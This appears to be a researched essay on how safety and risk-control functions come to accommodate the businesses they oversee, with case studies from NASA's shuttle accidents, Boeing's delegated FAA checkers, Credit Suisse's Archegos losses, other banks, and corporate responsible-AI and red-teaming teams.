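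Neither figure was much use if the first ring never sealed, as happened on STS 51-B, when erosion reached nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy explained that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the field joint.

Mulloy replied that NASA had already dealt with the cause. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so NASA raised the pressure to 200, which would blow through the putty and expose the fault. But the test was probably damaging the joint, because the air left holes in the putty and hot gas could shoot through them at the ring during launch. As NASA raised the test pressure on nozzle joints from 50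 to 100 and then to 200, the proportion of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. These percentages rest on few flights, and other things changed at the same time, but Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes.

NASA's safety and quality staff failed to raise the alarm as ring damage in the shuttle's field joints became more common. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a damaged ring in a field joint, compared with more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. Wiley Bunn, the head of quality at Marshall, told the commission that his staff had had the data and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page". The staff also kept labelling the joint "1R" in problem reports, as if it still had a backup. This mistake was still in the tracking system five weeks after the accident.

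In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close old problems. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote a memo proposing that NASA close the O-ring problem, although his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but that the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. The quality representative therefore gave no warning about it at Marshall's reviews for Challenger, according to one of his colleagues, even though there was no new evidence to justify dropping the objection.

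### A knowing gamble or a mistake?

Many people concluded that NASA's managers had taken a chance with the astronauts' lives. The managers were under pressure to fly often, because the agency had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared their decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little further. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

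Vaughan at first agreed, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the report's source documents in the National Archives, concluding that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA used to make decisions.

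Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that engineers expected the shuttle to return from every flight with some damage because its reusable design was unprecedented. In her account, the people who worked on the boosters all came to believe that the joint was an acceptable risk, and they started each new analysis from that belief. Pressure over money and time did less to make them ignore danger than to make it seem unreasonable to stop flying for lengthy tests. Following every procedure also reassured them that they had done what safety required.

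More senior people then had to rely on the engineers' conclusions. Before each flight, the contractor and the booster managers presented their analysis to a series of reviewers, the last of them at headquarters, whose job was to find flaws in it. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could only challenge what the engineers showed them. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how hierarchy, distance and specialised knowledge hide a problem even though nobody is concealing it. The analysis of the January 1985 damage filled 18 pages at Marshall but was cut to one chart at headquarters, which left out the effect of cold.

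On the eve of Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying, but NASA's managers found errors in their charts and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's representatives left the call to talk privately, and its managers reversed the recommendation. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. The managers had compared the temperatures only of flights with damage, and found no pattern. If they had included undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, whereas Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

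Good evidence supports Vaughan's view that most of these people did not think they were gambling. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting further damage to the joints but no catastrophe. NASA also stopped flights to repair faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. People who had simply put the schedule first would probably not have done so.

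Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is harder to accept. The commission found that Marshall had failed to tell the shuttle programme's managers about the launch constraint, as required. Vaughan, who studied NASA's procedures closely, responds that the commission mistook permitted conduct for violations. Even if she is right, some people clearly understood the danger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice-president in writing that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, told his colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the problem. The normalization of deviance explains why these warnings sounded exaggerated to managers, but it doesn't show that every manager who heard them believed the joint was safe.

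Who relaxed the standard matters more to the question of capture. Most were engineers and managers responsible for building and flying the boosters, which makes them the first line. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the launch, but their own managers overruled them. Challenger is therefore strong evidence that people can gradually accept a danger they once thought intolerable, but weaker evidence that a control function came to argue for speed. The reviewers at headquarters are a closer example, since they approved flight after flight as the damage grew worse, but they had an incomplete account that made the risk look small.

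### What had returned by 2003

After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's top official. It also began tracking trends in faults, allowed engineers to attend every stage of preflight reviews, and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing its crew of seven. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how a piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered through the damage and melted the wing's structure. Foam had struck the shuttle on every previous mission, and NASA had repeatedly accepted this without properly analysing the hazard. A few days after the accident, the shuttle's programme manager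 explained, "We were comfortable with it," while holding up a piece of foam.

Cameras had recorded the strike on Columbia in 2003, and while the shuttle was still in orbit, worried engineers asked for detailed pictures of the wing from military satellites. Managers turned the request down. They had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repairs after landing. Engineers had lost an argument in 1986 because their charts were flawed, and the satellite pictures might have won this one.

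The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not given the new safety office the direct authority that the earlier commission had recommended. Vaughan reports that each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which answered to the centre's head and was funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Headquarters had an independent office, but the people closest to the work depended on the programme much as they had before Challenger. The board proposed an independent technical authority. Other reforms had worked for a time and then lapsed, partly because of White House and Congress decisions about NASA's budget.

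The board's conclusions closely resemble Vaughan's but don't independently confirm hers, because she testified before the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. Her best evidence is that the last paragraph of her 1996 book on Challenger warned of another accident, because the conditions that had caused the first were still there. Her theory would lead one to look for the long history of accepted damage and the safety staff's lack of independence, though she did not predict that foam would be involved.

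Columbia, too, is a clearer example of dependence than of capture. The engineers kept their own judgement, but managers refused their request. The safety staff lacked the authority to stop a flight, and an office without that authority can stay silent for years whether or not its members have come to share the programme's view.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, delegates some of its checking to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement is practical because a manufacturer has many specialists who know its aircraft in detail, and the FAA would struggle to hire as many. It also gives checkers the access that NASA's outside panel lacked. But it makes them dependent on the company,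 as NASA's safety staff were on the shuttle programme, and they face competing demands from the FAA and Boeing when a delivery is late.

Congress examined this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A 2020 House committee report on the aircraft described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which a substantial minority of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure, and some feared the consequences of reporting it.

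The survey is good evidence that the pressure existed, though the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. It can't show how many employees gave in. Employees who report undue pressure can still tell the company's wishes from the FAA's rules, but those who had fully adopted the company's view might report none, because its requests would seem reasonable to them. Fewer complaints could therefore mean either that Boeing had improved or that its checkers had stopped resisting.

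Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel reviewing Boeing for the FAA reported that the change had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate but had not eliminated them. In September 2025, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing for a series of safety violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the checkers to sign off a 737 MAX that the checker had found did not meet the required standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. If the allegation is correct, the pressure had continued, but this checker still recognised a fault.

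Later that month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This offers a rare chance to look for capture directly, because both groups would inspect similar aircraft from the same factories. If Boeing's inspectors regularly passed faults that the FAA's inspectors rejected, differences between the aircraft would be unlikely to explain it.

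## How did bank risk managers come to accommodate the business?

Unlike NASA's safety staff, who couldn't stop a flight, the credit-risk team at Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, could veto dealings it thought too dangerous. In 2020 and 2021 the team watched one client, the American investment firm Archegos Capital Management, go far beyond the limits it had set for the firm. The team never forced Archegos back within those limits, and more than once it argued for raising them. Archegos collapsed in March 2021 and cost the bank about $5.5 billion.

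The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which four directors commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The investigators held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents. The bank paid for this work, as the trade publication Risk.net points out in *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, though the directors were harsh about the bank's managers. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority investigated separately. Its *Final Notice* (2023) goes further on some points but relies on the bank's report for parts of its account, so the two are not fully independent.

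### Deposits and limits

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and bet on share prices largely through swaps. In the usual kind of swap, the bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank buys the shares itself to cover what it may owe the client. It can lose money if the shares fall and the client stops paying, because it then owns shares worth less than it paid for them.

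To protect itself, the bank asks for a deposit, called initial margin. Suppose a client bets on $25,000 of shares and puts down 20 per cent, or $5,000. If the client defaults and the shares lose 15 per cent before the bank can sell them, the deposit covers the $3,750 loss. With a deposit of 7.5 per cent, or $1,875, the bank would lose the remaining $1,875. A deposit can also become inadequate because the shares rise. If they reach $30,000 and the deposit stays at $5,000, it covers only 16.7 per cent of the bet. Credit Suisse set Archegos's swap deposits as fixed dollar amounts, usually for two years.

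The bank also limited how much it could lose if a client defaulted, and it estimated that loss in two ways. "Potential exposure" was the most it expected to lose, excluding the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. A crash test estimated the loss if share prices suddenly fell by a set amount. The credit-risk team, part of the independent second line, set the limits. A separate risk unit was responsible for keeping clients within them and for setting deposits. Its job was to check the traders, but it was part of the trading business and belonged to the first line.

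### A discount that outlived its reason

Credit Suisse had reasons to be wary of Hwang. In 2012 his earlier firm, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in the United States and settled accusations of insider trading. Hong Kong later banned him from trading there for four years. When the ban ended in 2018, the business wanted to trade with Archegos in Hong Kong again. On 11 October the bank's financial-crime compliance staff decided to suspend Archegos, partly because their department had not reviewed it since it changed its name.

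The business objected, and within a week the compliance staff in New York and London had reversed their decision. The London team explained in a two-page memo that Hwang's firm had paid its fines, the alleged offences were a decade old, the ban had expired and other large banks still dealt with him. None of this was new on 11 October. But the staff did carry out some of the missing review, so they may have been persuaded, though hastily. One member of the bank's reputational-risk team was less convinced, and noted that the offender was the head of the firm, not a rogue employee, and was still there.

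The next concession had better evidence behind it. Archegos had been putting down an average of 20 per cent on its swaps, and in May 2019 it asked to put down less, saying that another bank offered better terms. Most of its swaps were then bets that prices would fall, which partly offset the shares it held through another part of Credit Suisse. The in-business unit and the credit-risk team calculated that even at 7.5 per cent, Archegos's deposits would be almost three times what the bank would lose in a severe crash. They agreed to the lower rate on condition that Archegos put down more for any holding larger than two days' normal trading in that share. The business never enforced this condition, although Archegos's holdings regularly exceeded the threshold.

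In February 2020 the head of the in-business unit died in an accident. The senior managers of the business replaced him with a colleague who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swaps desk and had never held a risk job. The new head had been responsible for the bank's relationship with Archegos, and he remained its main contact. The Credit Suisse directors accepted that business managers can become good risk managers, but doubted that a marketing role had prepared him for this job. His case doesn't fit the idea of capture well, because he had spent years representing the business's view of the client and already held it when he joined the unit.

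At about the same time, Archegos began using swaps to bet that prices would rise. By September 2020, about half of its $9.5 billion of positions at the bank were such bets. The swaps no longer offset anything, but the bank kept the discount, and the average deposit on them had fallen to 5.9 per cent.

### From "Severe Equity Crash" to "Bad Week"

On 24 August 2020 Archegos's potential exposure reached $528 million, against a limit of $20 million. Both risk groups distrusted this figure because the bank had changed its formula in January and staff had traced some of the alarming results to bad data. They trusted the crash test more, but it still put Archegos at more than three times its limit. On 25 August the credit-risk team insisted that Archegos couldn't add to its bets on rising prices without larger deposits.

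A few days later, the new head of the in-business unit asked to use a different test for Archegos. The usual test, "Severe Equity Crash", assumed that share prices fell by 30 per cent in developed markets and 45 per cent in emerging ones. The alternative, "Bad Week", assumed falls of 20 and 30 per cent. He argued that Archegos held shares in large companies, which are easy to sell, and that the bank could cancel the swaps on any day, so it only needed to survive a short crash. He also said the switch would help resolve the breaches. The credit-risk team replied that it was "comfortable" with this, and the two groups used the milder test until late February 2021. Archegos also failed the milder test, at nearly twice the limit.

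Nothing had happened in August to strengthen the argument about a short crash, though the argument isn't absurd. The bank had always been able to cancel the swaps. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff rarely used "Bad Week" to monitor hedge funds, and it suited clients whose holdings were very easy to sell and whose deposits often adjusted to the risk. Archegos's deposits did not adjust, and its holdings were so large that they were becoming harder to sell. The regulator concluded that the bank had approved the switch without due skill, care and diligence. The switch counts as a step under the test for capture because the credit-risk team eased its standard although the client had not become any safer.

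The bank responded to other breaches in much the same way:

| Date | Limit | Archegos's exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $20 million (potential exposure) | $528 million | Both risk groups doubted the formula and relied on the crash test |
| August 2020 | $250 million (severe crash test) | About $850 million | They switched to the "Bad Week" test |
| October 2020 | $400 million (a London subsidiary's own crash test) | $799 million | The credit-risk team obtained a temporary limit of $900 million |
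| December 2020 | $900 million (the temporary limit) | More than $800 million | The bank moved Archegos to a second subsidiary with a standard limit of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded |
| January–February 2021 | $20 million (potential exposure) | $46 million | The credit-risk team obtained a new limit of $50 million |

Some of these decisions also had other motives. For instance, the bank was already closing the first London subsidiary and moving all its clients. The last decision is the hardest to defend. In the same annual review, the credit-risk team downgraded Archegos to a rating that capped potential exposure at $10 million under the bank's guidelines, and recommended a limit five times as high. It also doubled the crash-test limit to $500 million without giving a separate reason. Within about two weeks of the $46 million reading, potential exposure had passed $200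 million.

### The second line makes the sales argument

The analyst who covered Archegos for the credit-risk team saw much of the problem early. On 3 September 2020 he told his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left the in-business unit, and that "a salesperson learning the role" now ran it. His supervisor agreed that the unit was not doing enough.

A month later, the same analyst sent senior risk officers in London his team's request for the $900 million limit, copying his superiors. He stressed that Archegos had always paid on time, called the client a "significant relationship", and warned that suddenly asking for larger deposits might do it "irreversible damage". The business was entitled to make these commercial arguments, but the officers in London needed the credit-risk team to tell them how dangerous the client was. The Prudential Regulation Authority found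 that credit-risk staff in London had noted drawbacks to the proposal but did not pass them on to the senior managers who approved it the same day. The new limit was only $100 million below the one for top-rated clearing houses and governments.

The analyst probably had not come to think Archegos was safe in those four weeks. He may have decided that a temporary limit was the best he could get, or written what his superiors wanted. A control function can therefore argue for the business while some of its members privately disagree, and its official requests may not reflect what they think.

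Senior managers had a chance to intervene on 29 September, when a new committee on risky clients met for the first time. The bank had created it after another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020 and cost it $214 million. Internal auditors had found that staff paid too little attention to Malachite's limit breaches. The new committee, which one member later said had no "teeth", discussed Archegos and asked the credit-risk team to report any changes, but set no deadlines.

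In February 2021 the credit-risk team wanted to return to the severe test and thought Archegos should put down about $1 billion more. The head of the in-business unit answered that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually provided $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money it already kept at the bank. Meanwhile, software engineers had calculated that Archegos would owe a further $3 billion if its swaps followed the same rules as its other holdings, where deposits adjusted to the risk. The directors found no evidence that the head of the unit shared this figure with the credit-risk team. He asked for gentler rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

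Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains, and both risk groups approved every payment. The bank owed Archegos this money but could also demand larger deposits at three days' notice. The business regarded that right as a "nuclear" option, although the credit-risk team had cited it as a reason for raising the client's limit. On 22 March the price of Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, began to fall. Two days later Archegos said that it could not pay what it would owe the next morning. The bank's loss was more than 300 times the roughly $16 million it had earned from the client in 2020.

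### Alarms that people could hear

The Credit Suisse directors concluded that the bank's systems had detected the danger, which had been "in plain sight" since at least September 2020, but that the people responsible for acting on it had failed to do so. They did not blame missing controls, and they found no fraud, illegal conduct or ill intent among the bank's staff.

This is largely right, but the systems were less good than it suggests. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, the formula for potential exposure gave a figure of about $220,000. The crash test was more useful, but it assumed that all shares fell together. Archegos could therefore improve its result by betting against the market as a whole, which gave the bank little protection if a few particular companies did badly. In January, even the severe test showed a loss of only about $1.5 billion. Staff could see that Archegos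 was far outside its limits, but none of their measures showed that the bank might lose $5.5 billion. A more accurate figure might have alarmed the senior managers who were not alarmed by the breaches.

Overwork is another possible explanation. The in-business unit's analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients, and the American credit-risk team was so understaffed that its reviews were often late. In October 2020 internal auditors reported 1,004 open breaches of credit limits across the bank's trading clients. New trading had caused 180 of them, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for an average of 100. Breaches had become ordinary at Credit Suisse, much as damaged O-rings had at NASA, where engineers stopped seeing them as a reason to ground the shuttle.

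Overwork can explain why a team is slow to act on a breach, but not why it would spend time writing to London in support of a higher limit or mention the value of the relationship. The technical excuses also look weaker in hindsight. Before the default, the business had moved four clients to deposits that adjusted to the risk, and afterwards it moved 195 in 90 days.

### The drive to make risk "more commercial"

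At Credit Suisse, some of the pressure on risk staff came from their own leaders. *How Credit Suisse rolled the dice on risk management — and lost*, an April 2021 *Financial Times* article republished by Swissinfo, drew on interviews with six current and former managers. Several current and former staff said the chief risk and compliance officer and other executives had wanted risk and compliance to be "more commercial" and "aligned" with the traders and dealmakers.

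A person close to the bank explained to the newspaper that the chief risk officer did not want her department to be an "academic ivory tower" that could "dismiss business out of hand", and that she wanted ambitious people to see it as a good place for a career. These aims are sensible and close to the "business partner" ideal that many control staff had adopted. The second matters because a risk department that attracts only people who have failed elsewhere will not stand up to anyone.

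The article also describes less attractive methods. The chief risk officer removed more than 20 of the department's senior managers, most of whom quickly found high-ranking jobs elsewhere. In October 2020 she personally overruled risk managers who had advised against lending $160 million to Greensill Capital, a finance company that collapsed the following March. One person involved at the time said that after so many removals, the risk department's culture was "not to say 'no' to the business any more".

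These sources were anonymous, they spoke after two disasters, and some may have had grievances. The chief risk officer declined to comment. The bank's own figures support part of the sources' account. Of the 94 managing directors in risk in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them not by choice. However, the Credit Suisse directors attributed this turnover to cost-cutting and did not describe it as a campaign against cautious people. Both accounts could be true. Either way, the staff who stayed had seen many of their seniors leave and may have drawn conclusions about what was good for their careers.

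No document connects this drive directly to the "Bad Week" decision. The people who agreed to it were several levels below the chief risk officer, who recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021. If the drive affected them, it did so by changing what they thought their job was.

### HBOS, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

The head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, lost his job several years before the bank needed rescuing in 2008. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast. He also said that the chief executive had dismissed him and put a former sales manager with no background in risk in charge of risk management. HBOS denied that it had punished him for his warnings. The accounting firm KPMG investigated at the bank's request and rejected his complaint, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

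The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the arrangement without settling that dispute. It reported in 2013 that successive group risk directors at HBOS had lacked experience in risk and had expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. A risk director in that position has good reason not to annoy people who may soon employ her. As with the Credit Suisse appointment in February 2020, nobody had to win over the previous head, because someone else took the job.

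In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then at the end of the month adopted a new model that cut the office's estimated risk by about half. Traders kept adding to their positions and lost more than $6 billion. A US Senate subcommittee investigation in 2013 treated the change of model as one of the main failures.

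Staff began developing the model before the breach, so they didn't invent it as an excuse. But an analyst in the investment office itself had built it, it ran on spreadsheets that people updated by hand, and an error in one formula made prices look steadier than they were. JPMorgan's own inquiry found some evidence that the bank's independent model reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing them for approval. If so, the reviewers were the control function that yielded to pressure, by approving someone else's measure too easily. The credit-risk team at Credit Suisse went further by arguing for higher limits itself.

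Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and customers rushed to withdraw their money. By its own models, the bank had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk for years. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank began in April 2022 to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This lowered the modelled risk, although the bank still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. The Federal Reserve judged that the new assumption had little support, since the bank had only a short history with many of these deposits and rising rates tend to make customers move their money sooner.

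This clearly shows a bank changing the measure after a breach. It is a poor example of a captured risk function, though, because the bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and there may have been nobody with enough standing to object.

### Changing the measure after a breach

Three of these four banks changed how they measured a risk after exceeding a limit on it. Each could offer a technical reason. Credit Suisse's staff thought a short crash was more realistic for this client, JPMorgan's thought the old model overstated the risk, and Silicon Valley Bank had commissioned a study of its deposits. Models do contain errors, and Credit Suisse's formula for potential exposure was unreliable. A bank that could never correct a model because it had just broken a limit would have to keep using inaccurate numbers.

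A limit is useful because people choose it before they know which profitable deal it will stop. After a breach they do know, so they have a strong reason to look for flaws in the measure that overstate the risk, and much less reason to look for flaws that understate it. If they look hard enough, they will probably find some. Even if every correction is honest, the corrections will tend to favour the business. Credit Suisse's staff spent weeks checking whether Archegos's potential exposure was really as high as $500 million, but approved billions of dollars in payments to the client soon after the same formula had put the figure near zero.

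Changing the measure may also be more harmful than ignoring it. While Archegos was breaching the severe test, the credit-risk team had a reason to keep asking what the business was doing about it. Each new test or higher limit gave the team and the business a task, such as preparing the request or moving the client to another subsidiary, and completing it felt like progress. The Credit Suisse directors thought the team had focused on eliminating the breaches without asking what they meant.

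### The banks that nobody investigated

All four cases come from banks that failed or lost billions, because those are the ones that regulators and parliaments investigate. This makes it hard to say how dangerous such accommodation is. For example, 90 of 100 banks might soften a measure after a breach, while the other 10 never do. If 9 of the 90 and 1 of the 10 fail, both groups have the same failure rate of 10 per cent. But an investigator who studied only the ten failures would find a softened measure in nine of them and might well conclude that it had caused those banks to fail.

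Credit Suisse's records contain some of the missing successes. Most of the 1,004 breaches that internal auditors counted in October 2020 did not end in disaster. From November 2017 until the following spring, Archegos itself broke another of the bank's limits, on how one-sided its bets could be. The bank was patient, and Archegos was back within the limit by June 2018. Staff who remembered this had some reason to be patient again in 2020. Statistical studies of bank risk functions can reduce the bias by including banks that did not fail.

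Archegos also allows an unusual comparison between banks, because several dealt with it and it told Credit Suisse that its positions at the others were similar. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs reported losses too small to matter. In October 2020 Archegos told the credit-risk team that Credit Suisse was the only one of its banks that did not adjust its swap deposits to the risk. If that was true, stricter deposits helped some banks but did not prevent Nomura's loss. These figures don't show whether risk staff at the banks that avoided large losses refused the client more often, or whether their traders sold faster once the collapse began.

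## What became of ethics and responsible-AI teams in technology companies?

In the late 2010s, after scandals over personal data and biased software, large technology companies began hiring people to check whether their AI products were fair and safe. Their teams are usually called "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". Unlike the credit-risk team at Credit Suisse, few of them can veto anything, and many have no agreed limit to enforce.

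Much of what outsiders know about these teams' work comes from five interview studies. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 15 of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics, and attended industry meetings. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, spoke to 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China about "red teaming", in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws. Five of the 17 were university researchers,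 and more than half had done red teaming for less than a year.

The interviewees were volunteers, and many came through personal contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova's team included employees of Accenture and Spotify, and one of Ali's co-authors worked at Google. These industry ties may have helped the researchers get frank answers, but nearly all the answers come from the ethics side of the argument. None of the studies measured products before and after an ethics team had worked on them.

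### Cooperation without authority

More than half of the people in Rakova's study worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 of the 26 did it in their own time. Being on an established team didn't guarantee influence either. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought into a major launch three months before the release date and hearing, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

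Ethics staff have to win over the product managers, who control the schedule and the budget. One way is to take up less of their time, which people in the industry call reducing "friction". A research manager told Metcalf and colleagues that an ethics process must add value and not be a "massive roadblock", or people would skip it. Some staff in Ali's study therefore concentrated on easy-to-use automated tools. Teams in Ahlawat's study built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare two versions of a product. Engineers then saw the results without having to ask, though one interviewee said they didn't necessarily act on them.

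Another way is to promise a better product. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, much as compliance officers in other industries avoided the "e-word". Instead, she told the teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Some of Ahlawat's interviewees used this argument tactically, to avoid a dispute about values. Others had come to believe that ethics and product quality were much the same thing. They had restated a duty as a business aim, as Edelman described personnel managers doing.

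Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff also narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and the remedy would clearly hurt the product. It was also hard to justify working on problems that affected few users.

An invented example shows what this can leave out. Suppose the medicines assistant answers a million questions a month, 980,000 in English and 20,000 in Polish. It gives dangerous answers to 3 in 1,000 of the English questions and 50 in 1,000 of the Polish ones, or about 4 in 1,000 overall. The safety team has time to work on only one language before the launch. It chooses English because a product manager will readily support an improvement for 98 per cent of customers. The team cuts the English rate to 2 in 1,000, which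 prevents 980 dangerous answers a month and lowers the overall rate to about 3 in 1,000, but Polish speakers still get a dangerous answer to one question in 20.

Although the team in this example has asked for less, it has not been captured if it still thinks the Polish answers are unacceptable and writes that down. If it records only its requests, later members may mistake them for the team's standard.

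A few people in Ahlawat's study seemed comfortable with their limited role. Several thought they should provide information and product managers should decide. This is a reasonable view of second-line work, because someone also has to weigh the benefits to users. One interviewee agreed with their company's decision to market a new technology as very experimental, because this left "room for it to mess up" and made it easier to release. This is about as close as the American interviews come to a control function arguing for speed. The label might still protect some users if it made them check the product's output.

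### When products improved

Despite their weak position, the interviewees described cases in which they had changed a product or could expect to. These usually depended on one of a few conditions:

| Condition | What ethics staff could achieve | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | They could change the direction of a product while engineers were still designing it | Product teams often consulted them only after training the model |
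| A legal requirement | One lawyer's statement that regulation required a fix could override executives' objections | Compliance took staff away from other work, such as explaining AI decisions to users |
| A public crisis | A tool that one engineer developed for sensitive content in high-risk periods led to a broader project | Companies gave ethics staff this extra power only for a time |
| A compromise | One product team accepted stricter limits on most of a generative AI system | It left unrestricted the feature that had worried the ethics team most |

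Some companies made ethics review a condition of release instead of relying on staff to persuade product teams. In Ahlawat's study, ethics staff at these companies read a product team's risk assessments and test results, required the most important changes before launch and let others wait for a later version. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for sensitive products, such as software that informs bail decisions, in which the ethics team can stay involved from start to finish. Ali favours such rules because staff no longer have to convince people that their work is worthwhile. She also warns that a product team might complete the steps it was willing to take anyway and ignore the harder questions.

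At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups of participants recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, available to people at many levels of a company. The participants were self-selected and interested in responsible AI, and product managers would probably have given different advice.

The only evidence for these improvements comes from the people who made them. But some of the best work may never become public. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a team that regularly stopped bad products could look idle to outsiders.

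### Testers whose bosses wanted them to lose

The Chinese red-teamers described more direct pressure. Eleven of them said testing started only after engineers had built the software, when any serious flaw would be expensive to fix. In these exercises, the "blue team" that defends the system is usually larger than the red team that attacks it. In one government project, 17 senior engineers defended a system against six junior testers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

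One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team made weather-forecasting software report disasters that had not happened, and managers at first thought the reports might be useful for publicity on social media. When the testers then got into the system and paused its weather sensors, the managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The testers disabled the monitoring features that their attacks relied on, although the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

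Both men worked for outside firms that test other companies' systems. Such firms have the same reason to keep clients happy as the accounting firms Moore and colleagues wrote about. Their bosses overruled the testers, who still thought the flaws mattered. But a client or regulator dealing with the firm as a whole would see something closer to capture, since the firm had eased its own test without evidence that the system was safer. Ren and colleagues didn't interview the bosses, who may have had other reasons, such as keeping the exercise within the agreed limits.

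An internal red-teamer at an online retailer presented the business's view as her own, saying that "we prioritize shareholder interests" and that her company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety. She reasoned that regulators would go after the worst offender, while the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience. She may only have been describing company policy, but if she agreed with it, her employer would not need to tell her to give way to the business.

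### Google and the launch of Bard

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project, and its Responsible Innovation team had the job of upholding them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a separate research group, Ethical AI, until Google pushed them out in December 2020 and February 2021, respectively, after a dispute over research. By 2023, the Responsible Innovation team had to review projects in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Two employees said that most other ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

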